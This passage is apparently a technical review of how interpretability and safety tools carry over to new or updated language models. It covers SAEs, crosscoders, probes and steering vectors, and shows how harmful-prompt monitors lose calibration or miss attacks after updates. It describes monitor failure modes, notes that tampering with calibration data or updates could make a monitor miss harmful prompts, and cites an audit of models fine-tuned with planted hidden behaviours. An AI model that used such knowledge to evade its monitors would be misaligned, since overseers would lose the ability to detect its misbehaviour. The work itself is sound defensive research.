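By these figures, the maps take about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run. The true share may be smaller, because the published SAE figure may be too low. An SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M has about 50 million parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training it on 4 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten times the published figure. The same calculation for the smaller SAE also gives ten times its published figure, so the relative saving is the same whichever numbers are right.

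Halving the compute needed to train the larger SAE saves 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, but training the smaller one takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶, so the head start saves compute only if the smaller SAE already exists. These figures assume that both models' activations are already on disk. For small dictionaries, the maps take more compute than they save.

The mapped SAE's head start may also shrink in longer runs, because its error falls more slowly. Chen and colleagues fitted power laws to the reconstruction error as a function of the number of operations. For Pythia, the exponent was −0.16 from a random start and −0.14 from a mapped one. For GPT-2, the exponents were −0.15 and −0.10. These are rough fits over a limited range, so they can't show where the two curves would meet.

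During training, the mapped SAE's latents moved less from their starting directions than those of a randomly initialized SAE. Some of the old labels might therefore still fit, which would matter more than the compute saved.

### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

Retraining a joint dictionary for every new model would repeat all the work, and the latents wouldn't keep their numbers or labels. Frozen-dictionary adaptation avoids this by combining the two routes. Joint training supplies the labelled latents, and the new model is connected to them afterwards, as with a map. Ognev and colleagues do this in three steps.

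1. They keep the original models' text and saved activations, and record where each matched stretch of text ends.
2. They run the new model on the same text and take its activations at those endpoints, skipping any that fall inside one of its tokens.
3. They train an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model and change nothing else. In half of the training steps, the original models jointly select the latents. In the other half, the new model selects them alone.

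To test the method, they trained SharedSAE on three of their four models and then added the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. They also added three other models to the full four-model dictionary. The table gives results when only the new model selects the latents. The last column is the FVE divided by that of the best single-model SAEs, which were trained until they stopped improving.

| Added model | FVE | Share of its own SAE's FVE, as published | Share of the best SAE's FVE |
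|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.793 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.769 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.776 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.812 | 0.984 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.779 | 0.972 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | – | 1.006 | – |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 0.795 | 1.010 | – |

The published shares overstate how close adaptation comes to the best available SAE, because they compare it with SAEs that made only eight passes through the data. For Gemma, such an SAE has an FVE of 0.825, but a fully trained one reaches 0.868. The adapted encoders and decoders also made eight passes, so the comparison is fair for equal amounts of training. But an engineer choosing between adaptation and the best available SAE should expect adaptation to lose about 5% of that SAE's FVE, or somewhat less if it trains longer. The SAEs' short training may also explain why two of the shares are above 1.

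Qwen3.5-2B is the hardest case, because three quarters of its blocks use a different form of attention from the original models. The new model has to select latents by itself in some training steps. Without those steps, Qwen3.5-2B's FVE when running alone was 0.349 instead of 0.779.

Ognev and colleagues compared their method with two others that take less compute to connect a new model to the frozen dictionary. In linear alignment, one map carries the new model's activations into Qwen3's space, Qwen3's encoder and decoder reconstruct them, and a second map carries the reconstruction back. The other method trains only a decoder for the new model and takes the latent values from the original models. In the table, "share" is again relative to the new model's own SAE.

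| Method | Trained parameters for Gemma | Share, Gemma | Share, Qwen3.5 | Correlation with the other models' latent values, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 75 million | 0.984 | 0.972 | 0.785 |
| Linear alignment with Qwen3 | 5 million | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Decoder alone | 38 million | 0.795 | 0.881 | – |

The full encoder and decoder reconstruct far better, but they are the same size as a new SAE and need as many training passes as the SAEs in the comparison. Training them took 45 to 49 minutes for each of the four original models. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from reusing the labels.

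For a team that mainly needs labels, linear alignment looks better than its share of 0.692 suggests. It has a sixteenth of the parameters of the trained encoder and decoder, and its latent values track those of the other models nearly as well. For the typical latent, 29.5 of the 50 strongest text positions also matched those of another model, compared with 32 for the trained encoder and decoder. A team may not need the larger adapter if it only wants to know which labelled latents fire on a text, but it probably does if it wants to put the reconstruction back into the running model.

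Reusing labels is safe only if each latent keeps its old meaning under the new encoder, which good reconstruction doesn't guarantee. The main safeguard is that the original models select the latents during half of training, and the correlation of 0.785 suggests that this mostly works. Ognev and colleagues also checked six labelled latents in three added models and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with the original models. These six had already proved consistent across four models, so they are a favourable sample.

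### A shared space with small adapters

The Universal Activation Bus, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, makes the per-model part much smaller by leaving sparsity out of the shared space. Each model *m* has an encoder and a decoder:

$$E_m(h)=\Phi^{in}\big(A^{enc}_m N_m(h)\big),\qquad D_m(z)=N_m^{-1}\big(A^{dec}_m\,\Phi^{out}(z)\big)$$

$N_m$ rescales the model's activations so that every direction has roughly the same variance. The adapters $A^{enc}_m$ and $A^{dec}_m$ are matrices that convert between the model's width and the 3,072 coordinates of the shared space. All the models share two small neural networks, $\Phi^{in}$ and $\Phi^{out}$. Training on four source models rewards each model for reconstructing its own activations and those of the others. It also pulls the shared vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart.

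After that, everything freezes. A new model *u* trains only its two adapters, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{self}+\mathbb E_x\lVert z_u(x)-c(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{self}$ is the error in reconstructing its own activations, $z_u(x)$ is its shared vector for text *x*, and $c(x)$ is the average of the four source models' vectors. For a model of width 4,096 the adapters have 25.2 million parameters, less than a tenth of an SAE with 32,768 latents.

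Adding a model to the shared space takes little text. Kim and colleagues added OLMo-2-7B using different amounts of text and measured how often OLMo's shared vector for a text was closest, among 3,600 candidates, to another model's vector for the same text. They also measured how well OLMo's activations were preserved after being mapped into the shared space and back.

| Matched positions | Right text found first | FVE after the round trip |
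|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 88–90% | −0.550 |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.696 |
| 100,000 | 99.6–99.7% | 0.734 |

The first 10,000 positions give most of the benefit. The source models don't have to run again, because their average vectors for 10,000 positions would fit in a file of about 60 megabytes.

Tools built in the shared space work on every connected model. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, on the four source models together. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on those models, about the same as the 0.963 for native probes. On OLMo, they averaged 0.959 without any adjustment, but there is no native OLMo probe to compare with, so we don't know how much performance was retained.

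Some of the properties were also too easy to be informative. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a probe could score well by distinguishing comments from news. Mathematics, science and factual questions have the same problem. For refusal, sentiment, emotion and bias, the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset, and the probes averaged 0.91 on OLMo. The bias probe scored lowest, at 0.853, compared with at least 0.956 on the source models.

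Kim and colleagues also trained a single sparse dictionary (an SAE) on the source models' vectors in the shared space and applied it to OLMo unchanged. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, whether or not OLMo was one of them. Of the methods described here, this one takes the least work to give a new model a dictionary, since it requires only the adapters. However, the shared SAE is less accurate than a native one. Replacing an activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised cross-entropy two to six times as much as using a native SAE's did, for example by 0.398 instead of 0.128 on OLMo.

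The shared space has a fixed width of 3,072 coordinates, which also limits the FVE for wider models. After rescaling, every direction counts about equally, so the best possible FVE for a wider model should be close to 3,072 divided by the model's width. The measured FVE matched this almost exactly.

| Added model | Width | 3,072 / width | FVE after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
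| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

For a model of width 8,192, the limit would be about 0.38. Most of what is lost varied little before the rescaling, and OLMo's cross-entropy rose by only 0.043 after the round trip, so losing it may be harmless on average. But successor models are often wider, and widening the shared space would require retraining the space and every tool in it.

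These results apply only to models that passed the screening for linear alignment with Llama. Kim and colleagues rejected Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B. The ten models they added after OLMo all belong to the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM or Falcon families, which the source models already covered. A different test gives better evidence for new families. They left each of the five main models out of the initial training in turn and added it afterwards, and the right text came first at least 99.6% of the time for every model.

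A rejected model might still work with a different map. Sadeghi and Becker used affine maps to move probes to and from Gemma-3-12B, and the probes kept most of their performance. They used a larger model and a different test, but the contrast suggests that the screening partly measures how well one particular recipe works on a model. Either way, any estimate of the work needed to add a model has to include the chance that it won't fit. The test requires only about 44,000 matched positions and no labels.

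### Borrowing labels from an existing dictionary

A team may not have to train a joint dictionary if somebody has already published a well-labelled SAE for another model. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use such an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which they call a Concept Atlas. They run Gemma and the new model on 500,000 short pieces of text and, for each piece, record the highest value reached by every SAE latent and every coordinate of the new model. They then fit a matrix that describes each coordinate of the new model as a mixture of the labelled latents.

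To find a concept, a user picks latents by their labels, such as several about secrets and deception. The matrix turns this choice into a score for every coordinate of the new model. The user can then look for the concept in the coordinates with high scores, and the full list of scores can serve as a steering vector.

Puri and colleagues estimate that this mapping makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper. The estimate is plausible, because training an SAE and labeling its latents usually takes billions of tokens, while 500,000 of their text samples contain about 15 million. For a model of width 4,096 and an SAE with 16,384 latents, the mapping matrix has 67 million entries. They tried five ways to fit the matrix, and the Procrustes method did best at both finding concepts and steering.

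The examples show that the search finds coordinates roughly related to the query, which is precise enough for exploring a model but not for building a detector. A query for chess led to coordinates in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that respond to chess moves and to the release notes of a chess program. A query for dreams led to one coordinate that responds to a passage about a character who thinks he is hallucinating and another that responds to a passage about someone falling asleep on a plane.

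Part of the looseness may come from keeping only the highest value for each piece of text. This avoids matching tokens between models, but it discards where in the text the value occurred. If texts about chess often mention Moscow, a coordinate that responds to Moscow will peak in the same texts as the chess latent, and the fit can't separate the two even though they respond to different words.

Linear alignment did poorly in the SharedSAE comparison, but that result is not quite a test of Atlas-Alignment. Ognev and colleagues adapted the method to map activations into Qwen3's space and scored the reconstruction, which Atlas-Alignment doesn't attempt. They also found that a ridge map did better than Procrustes for that purpose.

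### A reference panel

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, do more work at the start so that the reference depends less on one model. They train a crosscoder with 65,536 latents on four models of seven to nine billion parameters each, using 150 million tokens, and label the latents once to make an atlas. Adding a new model then requires only a linear decoder, which ridge regression can fit directly. To test how much worse the atlas works for a model added after training, they train two atlases from a pool of five models, one without Mistral and one without Qwen.

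| Model | FVE as a panel member | FVE when added later | Rise in cross-entropy as a panel member | Rise when added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

The losses are large, especially for Qwen, probably because the new model has no encoder. The panel alone determines the latent values, so the decoder can only describe how the new model tends to represent what the panel encodes. If only the new model treats a request as suspicious, the latent values won't reflect that.

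Like any crosscoder, this one requires more compute after training, because an auditor has to run all four panel models on every text. That is reasonable for auditing a few hundred transcripts, which is what Wu and Che intend, but monitoring every conversation this way would take far too much compute.

The atlas can still provide working tools for the new model. Wu and Che added the decoder directions of latents associated with refusal, which raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

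To cover what the panel misses, a second, smaller SAE is trained on the part of the new model's activations that the atlas fails to reconstruct. On ordinary web text, this SAE had 2,939 active latents for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. These latents need new labels, so labelling a new model takes about 4% to 10% of the work of labelling the atlas.

In a test with known answers, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote an invented dessert brand or one of two other odd causes. They ranked the second SAE's latents by how much more active they were on answers that showed the planted behaviour than on ordinary ones. The top latent matched the planted behaviour in all six runs. On Mistral, the same ranking put the best match 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. The second SAE ranked the match higher, but an auditor who read the top 20 latents would have found it with any of the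 three, and the ranking only works if the auditor already has examples of the behaviour.

Most of what the second SAE has to describe may be ordinary reconstruction error. The atlas leaves 73% of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen joins late, but it leaves 53% unexplained even when Qwen is a panel member. Wu and Che therefore go too far in describing everything in the second SAE as lying outside the panel "by construction". An auditor would have to work out which of the second SAE's latents reflect something specific to Qwen.

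### Checking the result

With all of these methods, each tool still has to be checked on the new model, because one tool can work where another fails. A good average can also hide a near-total failure on one topic. Kim and colleagues connected OLMo to a tool that describes activations in words, which other researchers had built for Qwen2.5-7B. Using the descriptions of OLMo's activations, a classifier picked the right topic out of nine for 84.9% of texts, compared with 95.3% for Qwen's own activations. But it recognised only 6% of the texts from the sentiment set, against at least 86% for every other topic. A sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information was in the shared space and got lost later.

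A team can start by testing a sample of the dictionary's labels on the new model. If 85 of 100 still fit, the true share is probably between 78% and 92%, which is precise enough to decide whether the dictionary is usable. But at 85%, about 4,900 of 32,768 labels would be wrong, and the sample wouldn't identify most of them, so the team would also need to test each latent that a safety tool depends on.

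Transferring a single probe may save nothing once it has been checked, because the labelled texts needed for the check could train a native probe instead. Kim and colleagues trained each native probe on 200 texts, as many as they used to test it. If the team still has the texts it used for the old probe, running them through the new model takes almost no compute. Transfer saves much more when the training texts are no longer available, or when the tool is a dictionary with thousands of labels.

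## Which route suits a safety tool when a new model is released?

The choice depends on how closely the new model is related to the old one and on what kind of tool the team wants to keep. Often neither route is the best first step, because the old tool still works on the new model or building a new one for that model takes little effort. The table shows which option the evidence favours in each case.

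| Tool | Quantised or fine-tuned version of the same model | New size or new family |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, labelled texts at hand | Test it unchanged and re-set its threshold; retrain if its ranking has suffered | Retrain |
| Probe, labels lost, secret or costly | Test it unchanged, then map the new activations back to the old ones | Post-hoc map, or a probe in a shared space |
| Steering vector | Test its effect on behaviour | Recompute it, or map it if the contrasting texts are gone |
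| Labelled SAE | Check its reconstruction and a sample of its labels | Frozen-dictionary adaptation, or a map if the team needs only the labels |
| No tool yet, danger unknown | Crosscoder with a loss for the difference between the models | Crosscoder with reserved latents |

### Does the old monitor survive an update?

Developers often change a model without changing its architecture. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to reduce the cost of running the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In both cases the activations keep the same width and roughly the same axes, so an engineer can test the old probe without modifying it.

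Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran this test on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear probes for four properties at six layers, with five random seeds each. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to up to 12 changed versions of each model, for a total of 2,520 combinations.

| Change to the model | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
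|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

A probe will usually still work after quantisation, but it is likely to perform worse after fine-tuning. The property a probe detects matters almost as much as the kind of update. Across all versions, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% of those for harmful prompts, 21% of those for high-stakes situations and 8% of those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may be one reason those probes did worst.

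Most of the information the old probe missed was still in the model. In the 42 combinations where Duan retrained the probe on the updated activations, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining can recover less after longer training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each stage also fell, to 0.792, so retraining would have avoided only about half of the loss.

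### How a good ranking can hide a broken threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold. If a probe flags any text that scores 5 or more, and an update adds 2 to every score, the probe will flag any text that used to score 3 or more, while its AUROC stays the same.

| Text | Score before | Flagged? | Score after | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
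| Harmless A | 1 | no | 3 | no |
| Harmless B | 2 | no | 4 | no |
| Harmless C | 3 | no | 5 | yes |
| Harmless D | 4 | no | 6 | yes |
| Harmful E | 6 | yes | 8 | yes |
| Harmful F | 7 | yes | 9 | yes |

Both harmful texts still score higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1 before and after the update. But the probe now flags half of the harmless texts. If the update had subtracted 2 instead, the probe would have missed text E, and AUROC would still be 1. Raising the threshold to 7 fixes the first case, and lowering it to 3 fixes the second.

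Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with its successor. They ran 18 test cases covering 16 updates, and the table shows six of them.

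| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, one step of chat training to the next | 0.8 | 83%, 78% | 0.987, 0.986 |
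| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over many random splits of the data.) On a million harmless requests, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The last row is more dangerous, because the monitor raised fewer alarms and missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 cases, so a team that checked only AUROC would not have noticed these problems.

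In the first phase of the study, false alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine cases that started from a base model. In the second phase, where most updates were to existing chat models, false alarms doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. Updates to a finished chat model may therefore be safer, and Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case* (2026) reached the same conclusion with other models. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in their two phases, which may explain some of the gap.

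Small shifts in the scores raise the false alarm rate sharply because a 1% threshold sits far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33. Raising the mean by 1 puts 9.2% of harmless texts above it, and widening the standard deviation to 1.2 as well puts 13.4% above it. With a 5% threshold, the same shift in the mean produces a higher false alarm rate, 26%, but a smaller multiple of the target. In the second phase, the change in mean and spread predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer.

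High similarity between the two models doesn't guarantee that a safety tool will stay reliable either. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on CKA, a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same texts, but false alarms still tripled.

### Repairing a monitor without new labels

The easiest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model, count how many reach the old threshold, and move the threshold if the count is off. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. It doesn't restore detection. For the Mistral base model's update, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the real traffic. An attacker who can tamper with them or with the update itself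 can make the monitor miss harmful prompts without setting off these checks.

Moving the threshold can't help if the probe's ranking has become less accurate. A team can then fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old one's and leave the probe unchanged, which is the post-hoc route applied within a single model. Duan tested 216 combinations, and this method repaired all 111 that needed it. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC to count as a success, but the typical results were much better. Probes for harmful prompts returned to an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the activations correctly.

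But a tool whose ranking has been repaired can still raise the wrong number of alarms. When Shire and Kim applied ridge maps, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 test cases. With Procrustes maps, it missed by that much in 13 of 27. Ridge regression shrinks the spread of the scores, which could explain the difference, though their tests of this explanation gave mixed results. After fitting any map, a team should reset the threshold using harmless prompts passed through the same map.

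### A new size or a new family

An old probe won't work unchanged on a model from another family. The realistic options are to map the probe to the new model, connect the new model to a shared space or dictionary, or build a new tool for that model.

Oozeer and colleagues applied the first option to safety interventions in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Sudakov and colleagues describe the method as mapping one layer of the first model to one layer of the second, then evaluating the map by its effect on behaviour. One test replaces a real activation with its mapped reconstruction and measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift. This suits interventions better than squared error, because a small error in a direction the model relies on can matter more than a large error elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite Oozeer and colleagues'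 paper as evidence that some models remain difficult to align, which is one reason they screened their own models first.

Moving a safety tool from a small model to a larger one of the same family should be easier. *PRISM* (2026) transfers intervention directions between same-family models that call external tools. It reduces each model's activations to their main directions of variation, then uses ridge regression to fit a map between these. It uses only harmless inputs, so a team can fit the map without collecting dangerous text. The risk is that the map drops directions along which harmless texts hardly vary.

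Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps kept most of a probe's performance between separately trained models, but Bakker and Louizos's transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed. The two routes haven't been compared directly on probes, so the lighter method, an affine map, is the sensible default for a single probe.

### When transfer beats retraining

A native probe needs labelled texts, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. Their main result is a formula for the error *E*, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, of a probe trained with *D* labels on a model with *N* billion parameters:

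$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{D_0}{D+D_0}$$

The first term, $E(N)$, is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model with unlimited labels. $D_0$ is the number of labels at which the probe is halfway from chance to that limit. For a probe that classifies statements as true or false on Qwen2.5 models, $E(N)=0.15N^{-0.22}$ and $D_0=3{,}400/\sqrt N$. These formulas give the following AUROCs.

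| Labels | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula also gives a rough break-even point. A native probe with *D* labels reaches a share *D*/(*D* + $D_0$) of the best possible above-chance performance. If a transferred probe keeps a share *r* of it, the native probe catches up at

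$$D=D_0\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

That is about 7,300 labels for the smaller model and 2,300 for the larger one at *r* = 0.85, or about 24,000 and 7,600 at *r* = 0.95. Larger models need fewer labels, so retraining becomes more attractive as models grow.

These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formula was off by 0.03 on typical measurements and by 0.115 on the worst, and the values of *r* come from other models and concepts. Wu and Wei also deliberately made their datasets hard by pairing texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. On some public safety datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was already close to its best with 32 labels, so transfer would save nothing there.

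Retraining for a new model can reuse existing labels, because a label such as "this request is harmful" describes the text and stays valid whichever model reads it. The researchers say that retraining requires new labels for a new model as well as for a new kind of harm. That is true for a new kind of harm, but their own experiments used the same labelled texts on all 20 models, and a team that has kept its texts can do the same.

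Transferring a probe is easier to justify when the labels depend on what the model itself did. Retraining a probe for deception, or for whether an answer will be correct, means collecting and labelling new examples of the new model deceiving someone or getting answers wrong. Expert labels can also be expensive, and some texts can't leave the organisation that holds them because they are private conversations or contain dangerous instructions. That organisation could share the probe's weights, and another could fit the map on harmless public text.

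In these cases, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to check the transferred probe, while training an equally good one from scratch could take thousands. A transferred probe can also serve as a stopgap from the day of release until a probe trained on the new model is ready.

### Dictionaries, steering vectors and unknown dangers

A labelled SAE benefits most from reuse, because thousands of labels would otherwise have to be redone. Joint training with frozen-dictionary adaptation is the better choice for a team that expects to add several models. Training a joint dictionary for only one successor is harder to justify if the old model already has a good SAE, since a pair of affine maps may be enough to reuse its labels.

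The old SAE may work unchanged on an updated version of the same model, but the model's average performance is a poor guide to whether it will. Duan cites earlier work by the same author in which compression damaged SAE latents even though the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, stayed stable. It is safer to test a sample of the old labels on the updated model.

A steering vector is the easiest tool to rebuild. Chen and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences for each vector, which take only 200 short runs of the new model, so mapping the old vector makes sense mainly when the original pairs are lost. Whether it rebuilds or maps the vector, the team has to steer the new model at several strengths and compare the change in its answers with the change in the old model's. It also has to check for incoherent text and for side effects on unrelated questions.

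According to Shire and Kim, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026) found that a probe may still recognise harmful requests after compression has made the model less reliable at refusing them. So even when the new model is only a compressed copy of the old one, a monitor that passes its tests does not prove that the model is as safe as before.

If nobody has built a tool for a danger, the team needs to compare the two models, and the joint route is the only serious option for this among the methods for reusing tools. Once an investigation confirms one of the crosscoder's candidates, the team can collect examples and train an ordinary probe for it.

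### What deployment demands of a probe

Probes in research papers are mostly simpler than the ones a product needs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The paper compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with a more elaborate probe, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

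| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised by an automated red team missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging hides a short attack. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest window average.

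An affine map can carry such a probe to a new model, because the map can be folded into the first layer of the probe's small network. But the probe reports the highest score from any window, which makes it sensitive to rare errors in the map. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows. If errors in the map gave each window an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 9% of these prompts would trigger one. Sadeghi and Becker's maps used a single activation from each short text, so a good result there doesn't establish that a map is accurate enough for prompts this long.

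Kramár and colleagues also weight errors unequally when they choose a threshold. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most traffic is ordinary. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions count least, because an occasional one is tolerable. Under these weights, a monitor whose false alarm rate rises from 1% to 15% is unusable, however well it ranks attacks above harmless traffic.

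A deployed probe can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. In one such cascade, consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. A team with a somewhat weaker transferred probe could widen the range it treats as uncertain and pay for more language model calls to recover part of the accuracy lost in transfer.

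Both routes require access to activations from both models, which outsiders don't have for closed models. They can run an open model over a closed model's transcripts and apply their tools to the open model's activations, but this shows how the open model represents the text, which may differ from what the closed model computed when writing it.

### Testing a transferred monitor before relying on it

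A team that carries a monitor over to a new model should first compare it with a native probe of the same design, trained and tested on the same texts. If there are too few labels for that, the team can at least compare the monitor with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a probe carried over to fine-tuned models had an AUROC between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning run. A baseline that used only the words reached 0.813, so at the lower end of that range, reading the activations added almost nothing.

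The next check is the false-alarm rate at the threshold the product will use, measured on harmless texts not used to set that threshold. A monitor with a true rate of 1% will typically flag between 0.4% and 1.6% of 1,000 such texts, so a test of that size can detect a fifteenfold rise but not a 50% rise. With 10,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The texts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share of such requests that Shire and Kim's probe flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48% after the Mistral base model became a chat model.

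Rare cases need their own examples, and a small sample leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a monitor catches all 30 examples of a danger, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. A team needs about 300 examples without a miss to rule out a rate above 1%. Few teams will have that many for the dangers that worry them most, so they may have to write or generate examples, which will differ from real cases.

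The last group of tests uses data unlike the texts used to fit the map and train the probe: long documents, conversations over several turns, other languages, disguised requests and the output of software tools. A native probe also loses accuracy on such data, so the team needs to measure how much more the transferred probe loses. If the two probes are similarly accurate on ordinary prompts but far apart on long ones, the map is probably the cause, and refitting it on long, unlabelled text takes less work than collecting new labels. The team then has to reset the threshold and count false alarms again.
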